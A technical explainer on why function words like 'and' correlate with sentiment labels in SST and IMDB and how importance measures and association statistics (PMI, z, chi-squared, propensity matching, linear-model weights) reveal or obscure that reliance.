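# Spurious token correlations in sentiment datasets and what importance measures show

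## Sentiment classifiers, importance scores and the problem of the highlighted "and"

A sentiment classifier is a model that sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into "positive" and "negative". It processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To find out why it put a text in one class, developers often use an importance measure, which scores each token's part in the prediction, and display the scores as shading over the text. In a favourable film review, the shading tends to fall on words like "funny" or "excellent", but it sometimes falls on "and".

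The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a dataset of film-review sentences introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), includes the one-line review "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny." Suppose that a classifier correctly labels it positive, and that the map shades "funny" strongly and "and" almost as strongly. The "and" joins "dark" and "disturbing", neither of which is praise. Human readers rated "surprisingly" and "funny" positive, "disturbing" negative and "and" neutral, according to the paper's *Supplementary Material*.

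Someone looking at the map could take the shading as an answer to any of three questions:

1. Does "and" go with the positive label in the data?
2. Does the model rely on "and"?
3. Should it?

Counting texts is enough to show whether "and" correlates with the label. In SST, the word leans mildly positive. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use it in a thought experiment in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and remark that there is "some truth" to the correlation. Reliance on the word is a property of a particular trained model, and two models trained on the same reviews can differ in it. Whether a model should rely on "and" depends on what the classifier is for, which can't be determined from counts or importance scores.

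A token can correlate with a label without the model using it, because other tokens in the same texts carry the same information. A model may also rely heavily on a token when it is debatable whether it should. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers trained on long film reviews learn to ignore most of the text once it contains a pattern such as "7 / 10" or "3 out of 10". This rule has some justification because a rating states the reviewer's verdict, but it doesn't give a developer the model of opinionated prose they wanted. Relying on "and" lacks that justification because the word states no verdict. If the importance measure works, its scores directly show only how much the model relies on each token.

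### The datasets

In 2005 Pang and Lee published a collection of 10,662 single sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, half labelled positive and half negative. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) reports an average length of 21 words. Pang and Lee took each label from the site's verdict on the film, "fresh" or "rotten", which is based on the full review, so a label can contradict the sentiment of its sentence. Socher and colleagues cite a sentence that begins "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying" but is labelled positive because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. Since the sentence contains "and", it adds to the count of positive texts containing that word.

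SST starts from the same snippets. Socher and colleagues ran them through a parser, which breaks sentences into nested phrases, and got 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three crowdworkers rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. Their instructions listed "and every book" as an example of a neutral phrase. SST labels therefore record how readers took the words, whereas Pang and Lee's record what the writer thought of the film. The binary version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences (about a fifth of the total) and keeps 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

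So SST holds direct human evidence that "and" expresses no sentiment by itself, but a classifier trained on the binary sentences gets only one label per sentence, with no indication of which words determined it. Socher and colleagues' tree-structured network reached 79.8% accuracy on positive versus negative sentences when they trained it on sentence labels only, and 85.4% when they added the phrase labels.

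The 2011 IMDB dataset consists of 50,000 full-length reviews, averaging 231 words each. The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. A rating of four or less out of ten makes a review negative, seven or more makes it positive, and the dataset excludes reviews in between. Each label applies to about ten times as much text as in SST, and nearly every review will contain an "and".

Published versions of these datasets vary in size, so token counts from one paper may not match those from another. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, train on 6,579 SST sentences and 17,212 IMDB reviews.

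### The classifiers

Four types of model recur in work on these datasets.

- Bag-of-words logistic regression gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and turns the sum into a probability, with no regard to order.
- An LSTM with attention processes the tokens in sequence, keeps an internal state for each position, and classifies a weighted average of those states.
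- A fine-tuned transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is a network that has already learned from a large body of general text and then trains further on the labelled reviews.
- A large language model can do the task from a written instruction or after fine-tuning, and its probabilities for the words "positive" and "negative" then serve as the output to explain.

The simplest type, a linear classifier over single words, reached 76.2% accuracy on the Pang and Lee sentences and about 87% on IMDB. It was a support vector machine, which Wang and Manning found to perform much like logistic regression. In tests by Madsen and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 94% on SST and 95% on IMDB by the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall. In long reviews, individual words without their order therefore carry most of the signal, so a model can easily pick up small regularities such as the one involving "and".

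### The importance measures

The model represents the tokens as vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, called embeddings, and its output for class $c$ is $f_c(x)$. This output is usually the logit, an unbounded number that a sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts into a probability. Every measure below assigns token $i$ a score $s_i$.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient at the token's position:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

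The gradient describes how fast the output changes under small changes to the embedding, and taking its length discards the direction. A high score on "and" therefore means that the output is sensitive at that position, not that "and" pushes the output towards positive. The "gradient" score also differs between papers, depending on which representation of the word they differentiate with respect to. Bastings and colleagues use the embedding, as here, and also try the sum of absolute values and the plain mean in place of the length. Madsen and colleagues use the one-hot encoding, a vector with one slot per vocabulary word, so their norm combines the sensitivity to every word that could have appeared there.

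Input times gradient keeps the direction:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. Using the token's one-hot encoding instead of its embedding gives the same product, because a one-hot vector has only one non-zero entry.

A gradient can be close to zero even where a token matters, because a well-fitted model's output flattens out once the evidence is strong. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for absent information, to the real text:

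$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

With enough steps $m$, the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$. Madsen and colleagues use 50 steps, which takes about 50 times as much computation as one gradient. Bastings and colleagues try 100 and 1,000.

Occlusion (many papers call it leave-one-out) needs no gradient. It compares the output with and without the token:

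$$s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text after someone deletes token $i$ or replaces it with a mask. Shapley values extend the comparison to every possible set of remaining tokens. With $N$ for the set of all tokens and $x_S$ for the text in which only the tokens in $S$ survive,

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f_c(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_c(x_S)\right]$$

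Shapley values can credit words that occlusion misses. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "witty" or "inventive" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, occlusion gives each a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other and the output stays at 1. The Shapley value of each is one half. Calculating Shapley values exactly generally requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so software such as SHAP relies on approximations.

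LIME also removes tokens in groups, but it samples the groups at random and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens survive, and $x_z$ the corresponding text. LIME chooses weights to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left(f_c(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\right)^2$$

and reports $s_i = w_i$. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more say to perturbed texts that stay close to the original. Bastings and colleagues ran it with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 perturbed texts for each input.

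Attention weights come free with an LSTM that has an attention layer. If $h_i$ is the internal state at position $i$, and $W$, $b'$ and $v$ are learned parameters,

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top v)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top v)}, \qquad u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b')$$

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, but they apply to hidden states, and the state at "and" already contains information from the words around it. A transformer also has several attention mechanisms, called heads, in each layer, and Madsen and colleagues note that there is no single agreed way to turn them into one score per token.

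| Measure | Signed? | Baseline | Output it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | None | Any chosen class, logit or probability |
| Input times gradient | Yes | Zero vector, implicitly | Any chosen class, logit or probability |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Explicit choice: zero vector, or the unknown-word, mask or padding token | Any chosen class, logit or probability |
| Occlusion | Yes | Deletion or a mask | Any chosen class, logit or probability |
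| Shapley values | Yes | Deletion or a mask, for many tokens at once | Any chosen class, logit or probability |
| LIME | Yes | Deletion, a mask or the unknown-word token | Any chosen class, usually its probability |
| Attention weights | No | None | No particular class |

The last column leaves two choices to the user, and papers do not always report them. One is which class to explain. In benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues explain the output for the gold label, the label that the dataset gives the text, because they do not want the model's mistakes to affect their evaluation of the measure. In deployment nobody knows the gold label, so the map has to explain the predicted class. When the model gets a text wrong, the two maps explain outputs for different classes. In a binary classifier with a single logit, switching the class reverses the sign of every signed gradient score but does not change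 the gradient norm.

The other choice is whether to compute the scores from the logit or the probability. Since $\nabla \sigma(f) = \sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f))\,\nabla f$, moving to probabilities multiplies all the gradient scores in one text by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of its tokens unchanged. Averages over a dataset do change, because the factor is 0.25 for a text on which the model is undecided and about 0.01 for one on which it is 99% sure. With integrated gradients the factor changes along the path, so even the ranking within a text can shift. This fits Bastings and colleagues' observation that, among the gradient-based measures, the choice made a real difference only to integrated gradients.

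### Faithful and plausible scores

An importance measure is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect what the model uses. Madsen and colleagues use the wording of Jacovi and Goldberg, for whom a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Scores are plausible if they fall where a person would have put them. Bastings and colleagues allow that plausible highlights may be good enough for a job like text annotation, but debugging needs faithful ones.

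If the classifier does use "and", a map that shades only "funny" looks more sensible but is less accurate than one that also shades "and". A developer who picks a measure because its maps look sensible therefore risks picking one that hides the spurious rules it should reveal. An odd-looking map isn't necessarily accurate either, since a noisy measure will also shade odd words.

Applying several importance measures to the same text may not show whether a model relies on a spurious token. Bastings and colleagues show four measures for one SST-2 sentence and one BERT model. The gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, input times gradient and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected the model of tying actors' names to a label could find support in these scores both for and against that suspicion. Agreement between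 the measures would also have been weak evidence. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to studies that judged attention weights by their correlation with gradients, when nobody had shown the gradients to be faithful.

Researchers have no correct explanation of a large network's prediction to check importance scores against, so they test something narrower. Madsen and colleagues mask the high-scoring tokens, retrain the model, and check whether it does worse than after random masking. Bastings and colleagues plant a token that determines the label and check whether the importance measure ranks it first. The two tests can rank measures differently. Integrated gradients did best for RoBERTa on both film-review datasets under masking and retraining, but with BERT they were far worse than the plain gradient norm at finding planted tokens.

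## Measuring how strongly a token goes with a label

Counts are enough to check whether "and" goes with the positive label, but the result depends on the statistic. Some statistics measure how strongly the texts containing a word lean towards a label, while others measure how unlikely that lean would be by chance. The two kinds can rank the same two words in opposite orders.

### A worked example

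A fictitious dataset contains 5,000 film-review sentences, 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative. The word "and" occurs in 1,500 of the positive sentences and 1,000 of the negative ones, while "excellent" occurs in 160 positive sentences and 40 negative ones. Each sentence counts once, even if it repeats the word. Real reviews show a similar pattern.

The simplest measure is the probability of the label given the token, which is the share of the token's texts that have the label:

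$$\hat{p}(\text{positive} \mid \text{token}) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that contain the token, and $n_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of those that are positive. The result is 0.6 for "and" and 0.8 for "excellent", compared with 0.5 for a sentence picked at random.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this share with the label's share of the whole dataset:

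$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{\hat{p}(\text{positive} \mid \text{token})}{\hat{p}(\text{positive})}$$

The PMI is $\log_2(0.6/0.5) = 0.26$ bits for "and" and $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits for "excellent". A PMI of zero means the token carries no information about the label. In a balanced dataset the denominator never changes, so PMI and $\hat{p}$ rank tokens in the same order.

PMI does not account for how often a token occurs. A misspelling that occurs once, in a positive sentence, has $\hat{p} = 1$ and a PMI of 1 bit, the highest possible value here, so it outranks "excellent". A file of word weights that comes with the IMDB dataset has the same weakness, although the weights are not PMI values. The course page *DS2000 (Spring 2019, NCH) :: Lecture 7b* (2019) prints some of them. "Barcode" and "linoleum" are at the positive end with 4.5, and "doorknobs" and "rectangle" are at the negative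 end with −4.5, while "great" has 1.09 and "and" has 0.20. Analysts who use PMI usually drop rare words first, using a cutoff they must choose by hand.

The z-statistic builds frequency in. It divides the lean by its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The reference value $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the token were unrelated to the label, which here is 0.5. In an unbalanced dataset, $p_0$ can be the label's overall share, as *CKBP v2* (2023), a paper on a commonsense dataset, sets it. For "and", the standard error is 0.01, so $z = 0.1/0.01 = 10.0$. For "excellent", it is 0.035, so $z = 0.3/0.035 = 8.5$.

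Chi-squared starts from a table with four cells: token present or absent, label positive or negative. In each cell it compares the observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that would occur if token and label were unrelated:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

For "and", the expected count $E$ is 1,250 in all four cells and each observed count differs from it by 250, so the sum is $4 \times 250^2/1250 = 200$. For "excellent", the expected counts are 100, 100, 2,400 and 2,400, and each observed count differs from its expected count by 60, so the sum is $2 \times 60^2/100 + 2 \times 60^2/2400 = 75$.

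| Token | Positive | Negative | $\hat{p}$(positive) | PMI (bits) | $z$ | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 10.0 | 200 |
| excellent | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 8.5 | 75 |

The label split among sentences containing "excellent" is three times as far from even as the split among those containing "and". But "and" occurs in 12.5 times as many sentences, which makes its standard error about 3.5 times smaller and gives it the higher $z$. The gap is larger under chi-squared because that measure also counts the sentences without the token. Among sentences without "and", negative ones outnumber positive ones three to two, while sentences without "excellent" are almost evenly split.

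A token can have a high $z$ and still be weak evidence of any single sentence's label. If we know only that a sentence contains "and", the odds that it is positive are just three to two. Over the whole dataset, though, "and" predicts more labels correctly than "excellent", which is more strongly associated with the positive label. A rule that calls a sentence positive if it contains "and" and negative otherwise gets 60% of the 5,000 right. The same rule with "excellent" gets 52.4%, because the other 4,800 sentences don't contain the word and its absence isn't useful for predicting their labels.

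### How large a lean has to be

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses the z-statistic to search datasets for artefacts. Its main case is SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, $p_0$ is one third.

They test each of about 28,000 vocabulary items. At the usual significance level of 0.01, some 280 of those tests would raise a false alarm even if no word leaned at all. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, and the bar rises to a $z$ of about 4.96. For a two-label dataset, solving the formula for $\hat{p}$ shows how far a token has to lean before the test flags it:

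$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z^*}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

With $z^* = 4.96$, the share of a token's texts that have the same label must reach 0.55 for a token in 2,500 texts and 0.675 for a token in 200. For a token in 25 texts, practically all of them must have the same label. Both words in the example exceed the threshold.

Gardner and colleagues point out that ranking by PMI applies the same cutoff at every word frequency, so it misses common words that lean modestly toward one label. On SNLI, their test flags far more words than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to". *Correlation-Based Method for Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared ten metrics on Twitter sentiment data and showed a similar split. PMI ranked "glad" first, while two of the other metrics ranked the exclamation mark first.

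### Counts from real film reviews

The pattern in the example also holds in IMDB. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, ranked words by chi-squared on 25,000 IMDB reviews, the training half of his 50,000. The top five were, in order, "worst", "bad", "and", "great" and "waste". "And" ranked above "great", and "excellent" was not in the top five.

The course notebook *Sentiment classification using simple neural network* prints how often common words occur in the positive and negative halves of 25,000 IMDB reviews. The last two columns below are calculated from its counts, with $p_0 = 0.5$.

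| Token | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Share positive | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 89,722 | 74,385 | 0.547 | 37.9 |
| great | 6,419 | 2,640 | 0.709 | 39.7 |
| excellent | 1,683 | 388 | 0.813 | 28.5 |
| the | 173,324 | 163,389 | 0.515 | 17.1 |

These $z$ values are too high because the formula treats every occurrence as independent evidence, even though a single long review can use "and" thirty times. Gardner and colleagues also count repeated occurrences separately, but SNLI sentences are short, so repeats matter less there.

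The ranking of "and" above "excellent" is also uncertain. If positive reviews are slightly longer, every common word will occur more often in them, and 0.5 is the wrong reference value. Using the share for "the", 0.515, as a rough correction lowers "and" to 25.9 and "excellent" to 27.1, which reverses their order. Both words still lean clearly positive after the correction.

There seems to be no published table of token counts by label for SST. Anyone who needs the figure for "and" has to count it in the 6,920 training sentences. The IMDB numbers are a poor substitute because IMDB texts are much longer.

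### Presence and count in long reviews

Whether one records only that "and" is present or counts how often it occurs matters little in a sentence of about 20 words but a lot in a full-length review. Selivanov (2025), in *Analyzing Texts with the text2vec package*, reports that "and" occurs 26,917 times in 4,000 film reviews, an average of nearly seven times per review, and that 3,868 of the reviews (97%) contain it.

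When almost every review contains a word, the word's presence can hardly correlate with the label. Suppose that half of 4,000 reviews are positive and that all 132 reviews without "and" are negative, the most extreme case possible. Only 51.7% of the reviews that contain "and" (2,000 of 3,868) would be positive. Counts are not limited in this way, because positive reviews could still use "and" eight times on average and negative ones six.

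Paul does not state which of the two versions his chi-squared test used, but his ranking of "and" in third place is much easier to explain if he used counts. Testing the notebook's counts against an even split gives a chi-squared of about 3,240 for "bad", 1,580 for "great", 1,430 for "and" and 810 for "excellent", which is close to his order. A reader comparing token statistics from two papers on long texts should find out which version each used before treating a difference as real.

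### Why "and" leans positive

At least three explanations are possible. Positive texts may be longer. Reviewers may join words of praise ("funny and moving") more readily than words of criticism. Or the word may be common in discussions of subjects that reviewers like.

The notebook's counts suggest that review length is not the main reason "and" occurs more often in positive reviews. If it were, all common function words would increase by about the same proportion. However, "and" occurs 21% more often in positive reviews, "the" 6% more often, and "to" 3% less often. Length may account for part of the increase in "and", roughly as much as the 6% increase in "the".

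The evidence that "and" leans positive because it joins points of praise is only suggestive. Other words that add one thing to another also lean positive, with 66% of the uses of "both" and 61% of the uses of "also" in positive reviews. "But" is close to even at 49%, and "or" leans negative at 43%. This pattern would fit favourable reviewers listing merits while unfavourable ones set out alternatives and objections, but it would also fit a difference in sentence length. Positive reviews have 56 uses of "and" per 100 full stops and negative reviews have 44, though the dataset splits an ellipsis into separate full stops, which makes the comparison less reliable. A direct test would count what appears on either side of each "and", and none of the works discussed here does that.

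Topic is harder to check by counting, because it affects many words at once. In Paul's example, fast-food places get low ratings in a set of restaurant reviews, so "drive-thru" correlates with the negative label although the word is neutral. The type of restaurant is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the wording and the rating.

### Matching texts by context

Paul's remedy is propensity score matching, a technique from medical and social research for cases where nobody can run a randomised trial. Researchers pair each person who received a treatment with an untreated person who was about equally likely to receive it, and compare the outcomes. In Paul's version the texts are the people, a word is the treatment, and the label is the outcome. For each word in the vocabulary he goes through these steps:

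1. Train a logistic regression to predict, from all the other words in a text, whether the text contains the word. Its output is the text's propensity score.
2. Sort the texts into 100 bins by score.
3. For each text that contains the word, look in its bin for texts without the word. If there are none, move outwards to the nearest bin that has some, and pick one at random. Each text can serve only once.
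4. Discard pairs whose scores lie too far apart. The limit is a multiple of the standard deviation of the scores, and Paul tunes the multiple on development data.
5. Compare the labels within the pairs using McNemar's test.

McNemar's test ignores pairs in which both texts have the same label. If $b$ is the number of pairs where only the text with the word is positive, and $c$ the number where only the text without it is positive, the statistic is

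$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Paul's own definition is looser. He uses the number of texts with the word and a negative label, and the number without the word and with a positive label, but does not say to count only disagreeing pairs. Over all pairs, those two numbers would not measure the word's effect. If 80 of 100 texts with the word and 80 of 100 without it were positive, the two numbers would be 20 and 80, and the statistic would be 36 even though the word made no difference. Someone reimplementing the method should count only the disagreeing pairs.

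Matching changed the top five words in all three of Paul's datasets.

| Dataset | Top five by chi-squared | Top five after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews | told, great, rude, best, said | great, caring, rude, best, excellent |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | worst, bad, and, great, waste | great, excellent, wonderful, best, love |
| Product reviews | waste, money, great, worst, best | excellent, wonderful, great, waste, bad |

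"Excellent" is in every list after matching and in none before. "And", "told", "said" and "money" have gone.

In the doctor reviews, "said" correlates more strongly with the negative label than "horrible" does. Patients tend to use it when describing office staff, missing records or a long wait, and most of what they write about these is negative. In one pair that Paul prints, a review containing "said", with a propensity of 0.80, is matched with a review without it, with a propensity of 0.79. The first complains that the doctor brushed off a side effect, and the second that the practice would not see a patient without records. Both are negative, so the pair provides no evidence that "said" itself goes with the negative label.

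Even so, the word only fell from fifth place to tenth. Some of the pairs were poorly matched. In another pair, a negative review with a propensity of 0.63 was matched with a positive one, about a helpful receptionist, with a propensity of 0.50. Poor matches leave part of the confounding in place, so tenth place may overstate the word's own effect. The propensity score also accounts only for context that the other words in the text reveal.

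The method is less informative for "and" in film reviews because few reviews lack the word. If 97% of Paul's 25,000 training reviews contain "and", as in Selivanov's sample, only about 800 reviews without it are available as partners. McNemar's statistic cannot exceed the number of pairs, so "and" would have dropped in the ranking even if its association with a label had nothing to do with context. Its absence from the matched list is therefore weak evidence that topic explains the association.

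Paul also tested whether the matched words make better classifiers. He trained logistic regressions on increasing numbers of top-ranked words and averaged the F1 scores. Matching beat chi-squared by an average of 0.021 when the test reviews came from the same dataset and by 0.053 when they came from a different one. The largest gain was for a classifier trained on films and tested on products, which scored 0.49 with chi-squared and 0.67 with matching. The larger gain across datasets would be expected if chi-squared favours words whose link to the label holds only within one kind of review. With just the top 10 or 20 words, however, matching did worse on films, because nearly all its top-ranked words were positive and the classifier had few words for identifying bad reviews. Later methods estimate a word's effect on the label more directly.

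### How selection produces a lean

Paul treats a token's lean toward a label as a product of context, while Gardner and colleagues describe it as the result of selection, which lets them work out what happens as a dataset grows. They start from an ideal dataset in which no single token carries information about the label, so $p(\text{positive} \mid \text{token}) = 0.5$ for every token. They call a task with this property a competency problem and argue that sentiment analysis should be one, since even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. *WANLI* (2022), a paper on a later inference dataset, notes in a footnote that other researchers dispute this.

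Now suppose someone collects texts from this ideal source in a biased way. Whenever a text contains the token and is negative, the collector rejects it with probability $r$ and draws another. Let $f$ be the share of texts that contain the token.

- Texts with the token and a positive label make up $f/2$ of the source, and the collector keeps all of them.
- Texts with the token and a negative label also make up $f/2$, and the collector keeps a fraction $1 - r$ of them.

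Among the texts that contain the token and survive, the positive share is

$$p = \frac{f/2}{f/2 + (1-r)f/2} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With no rejection, $p$ is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as $r$ approaches 1. The frequency $f$ cancels out. Solving for $r$ gives $r = 2 - 1/p$, so in the example the rejection rate is one third for "and" and three quarters for "excellent". As a check, if 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative sentences contain "and", removing a third of the negative ones leaves 1,000 negative sentences, which gives $p = 1{,}500/2{,}500 = 0.6$.

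Gardner and colleagues offer the procedure as an approximation of what human habits do to a dataset, not as a psychological model. Nobody actually rejected IMDB reviews this way, but if reviewers use "and" more when they praise, the collected reviews look as though someone had thrown out some of the negative ones.

The formula contains no sample size, so more data from the same source brings $\hat{p}$ closer to $1/(2-r)$ rather than to 0.5. With four times as many sentences, "and" would still have a share of about 0.6, but its $z$ would double from 10 to 20. More data also makes smaller leans detectable. A token with a share of 0.51 passes the corrected threshold once it has occurred about 61,500 times. Consistent with this, Gardner and colleagues found many fewer flagged words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset.

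Combining data from different sources can help if their biases are unrelated and tend to cancel out, but it won't remove biases that come from habits most writers share. If English-speaking reviewers in general commonly join words of praise with "and", adding more reviewers won't make "and" any less associated with the positive label.

Another remedy is to edit existing texts and relabel them. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues show that such edits remove the lean if they change the label about half of the time, but not if they always change it. Suppose that editors reverse the sentiment of every sentence in the example but leave "and" in place. The edited set then has 1,000 positive and 1,500 negative sentences with "and", a lean of the same size in the other direction. (Combining the original and edited sentences would balance the word.) In an earlier set of edited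 IMDB reviews, every edit changed the label, and the token statistics of the edited reviews were spread much like those of the originals. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the label changed in 43% of edits for the median token, and almost all tokens in the edited questions fell below the threshold.

### Whether models pick up the lean

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether trained models learn these associations between words and labels. They used two inference datasets, SNLI and the much smaller RTE, so the results are not about sentiment. They took every word that occurs at least 20 times and assigned it to the label for which its $z$ was highest. For each label, they then picked the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest.

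The researchers gave the model one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the label. If the model had learned nothing about single words, the two groups of 50 words should have scored about the same.

| Dataset and model | Label | High-$z$ words minus low-$z$ words |
|---|---|---|
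| RTE, RoBERTa | Entailment | +2.2 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Entailment | +14.7 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Neutral | +7.9 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Contradiction | +12.5 points |

Gardner and colleagues attribute the small effect on RTE to the dataset's size, which is about a hundredth of SNLI's. The high-$z$ groups contain many common words that appear only slightly more often with one label, such as "for", "to", "there" and "near", so the effect extends beyond words that nearly always go with one label. But a one-word input is unlike anything in the training data, and a model that relies on "near" when it is the only word may give it little weight in a full sentence.

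## How a correlation becomes an importance score in a linear model

In logistic regression over single words, a correlation can be followed by hand from the counts to the score. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a sentence contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model's logit for the positive class is

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and training picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

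### From counts to weights

Suppose that words occur independently of each other within each class. Among positive sentences, for instance, those with "excellent" are no more likely than the rest to contain "and". Let $p_i$ be the share of positive sentences that contain word $i$, and $q_i$ the share of negative ones. By Bayes' rule, a word that is present adds $\log(p_i/q_i)$ to the log odds that the sentence is positive, and a word that is absent adds $\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$. The weight is the difference between the two, known as the log odds ratio:

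$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i\,(1-q_i)}{q_i\,(1-p_i)}$$

In the fictitious dataset, "and" occurs in 60% of positive and 40% of negative sentences, so its weight is $\log 2.25 = 0.81$. "Excellent" occurs in 6.4% of positive and 1.6% of negative sentences, which gives a weight of $\log 4.21 = 1.44$. The terms for absent words go into $w_0$, which is −0.46 if these two words are the whole vocabulary. A sentence with both words then has a logit of $-0.46 + 0.81 + 1.44 = 1.79$, or odds of six to one that it is positive.

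The z-statistic ranked "and" above "excellent", but the weights reverse that order. A weight measures how much one occurrence of a word should change the prediction. The number of sentences containing the word affects how precisely training can estimate the weight, but not the value being estimated.

### What each measure returns

In a linear model, most of the importance measures give the same score. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so averaging it along a path, as integrated gradients do, still gives $w_i$. Deleting a word lowers the logit by $w_i$ no matter which other words remain. The Shapley value averages these drops over sets of remaining words, so it is also $w_i$. LIME's linear fit to the logit recovers $w_i$ exactly if the fit has no penalty on the weights.

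The score depends on the baseline. One natural choice is an empty sentence. Another is the average sentence, in which each $x_i$ equals $\mu_i$, the share of sentences containing the word. No real sentence has these values, since they are fractions, such as 0.5 for "and" and 0.04 for "excellent". Shapley software often uses this baseline in effect, by filling in the missing words from other sentences in the dataset and averaging the results. For a linear model, the score is then $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*).

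| Measure | Score | "and" present | "and" absent | "excellent" present | "excellent" absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_i$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Input times gradient, occlusion, LIME | $w_i x_i$ | 0.81 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, empty baseline | $w_i x_i$ | 0.81 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, mean baseline | $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ | 0.41 | −0.41 | 1.38 | −0.06 |

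Switching to the mean baseline halves the score of "and" and barely changes that of "excellent". Half of all sentences contain "and", so its presence differs less from the average. The mean baseline also scores missing words, so a sentence without "and" gets −0.41 for its absence. A bar chart of features can show this score, but shading over the text cannot.

### One sentence and the whole dataset

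"Excellent" outscores "and" in every sentence that contains both, whichever baseline the measure uses. Averaging over the dataset reverses this. The mean absolute occlusion score is the size of the weight times the share of sentences with the word:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{texts}} |w_i x_i| = |w_i|\,\mu_i$$

That is $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.41$ for "and" and $1.44 \times 0.04 = 0.06$ for "excellent". With Shapley values and the mean baseline, the average is $2|w_i|\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, which is 0.41 for "and" and 0.11 for "excellent". The gap narrows because "excellent" now gets a small score in the 4,800 sentences without it.

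So a developer who looks at shaded sentences will conclude that "excellent" matters more than "and", while one who looks at a global bar chart will find "and" about seven times as important. Both are reading their scores correctly. Reviewers use many different words for praise, each fairly rare, so the total for "excellent" is much smaller than the total for "and". A function word near the top of a global ranking may therefore have only a modest effect on any one prediction.

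"Global" also has more than one meaning. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reserve it for scores that depend on the model but not on the input. The weight is such a score, and it puts "excellent" first. Averaging a word's scores over only the sentences that contain it also puts "excellent" first. Averaging signed scores over all sentences under the mean baseline gives zero for every word, because the positive and negative departures from the mean cancel. A global ranking is hard to interpret unless its author states which average it uses.

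### A correlated word with no weight

The weight of 0.81 depends on the assumption that words are independent within each class, which real reviews violate. Suppose that reviewers use "and" mainly to join words of praise, and that the model has a feature for whether a sentence contains praise. The counts for "and" could then break down like this:

| Praise | "and" | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
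|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,400 | 700 | 67% |
| Yes | No | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| No | No | 400 | 1,200 | 25% |

The totals for "and" are still 1,500 and 1,000, and its $z$ is still 10. But once we know whether a sentence contains praise, "and" adds no information about the label. Logistic regression gives the praise feature a weight of $\log 6 = 1.79$ and "and" a weight of zero. If we remove the praise feature and retrain on the same data, the weight of "and" goes back to 0.81, because a word's weight depends on which other features are in the model.

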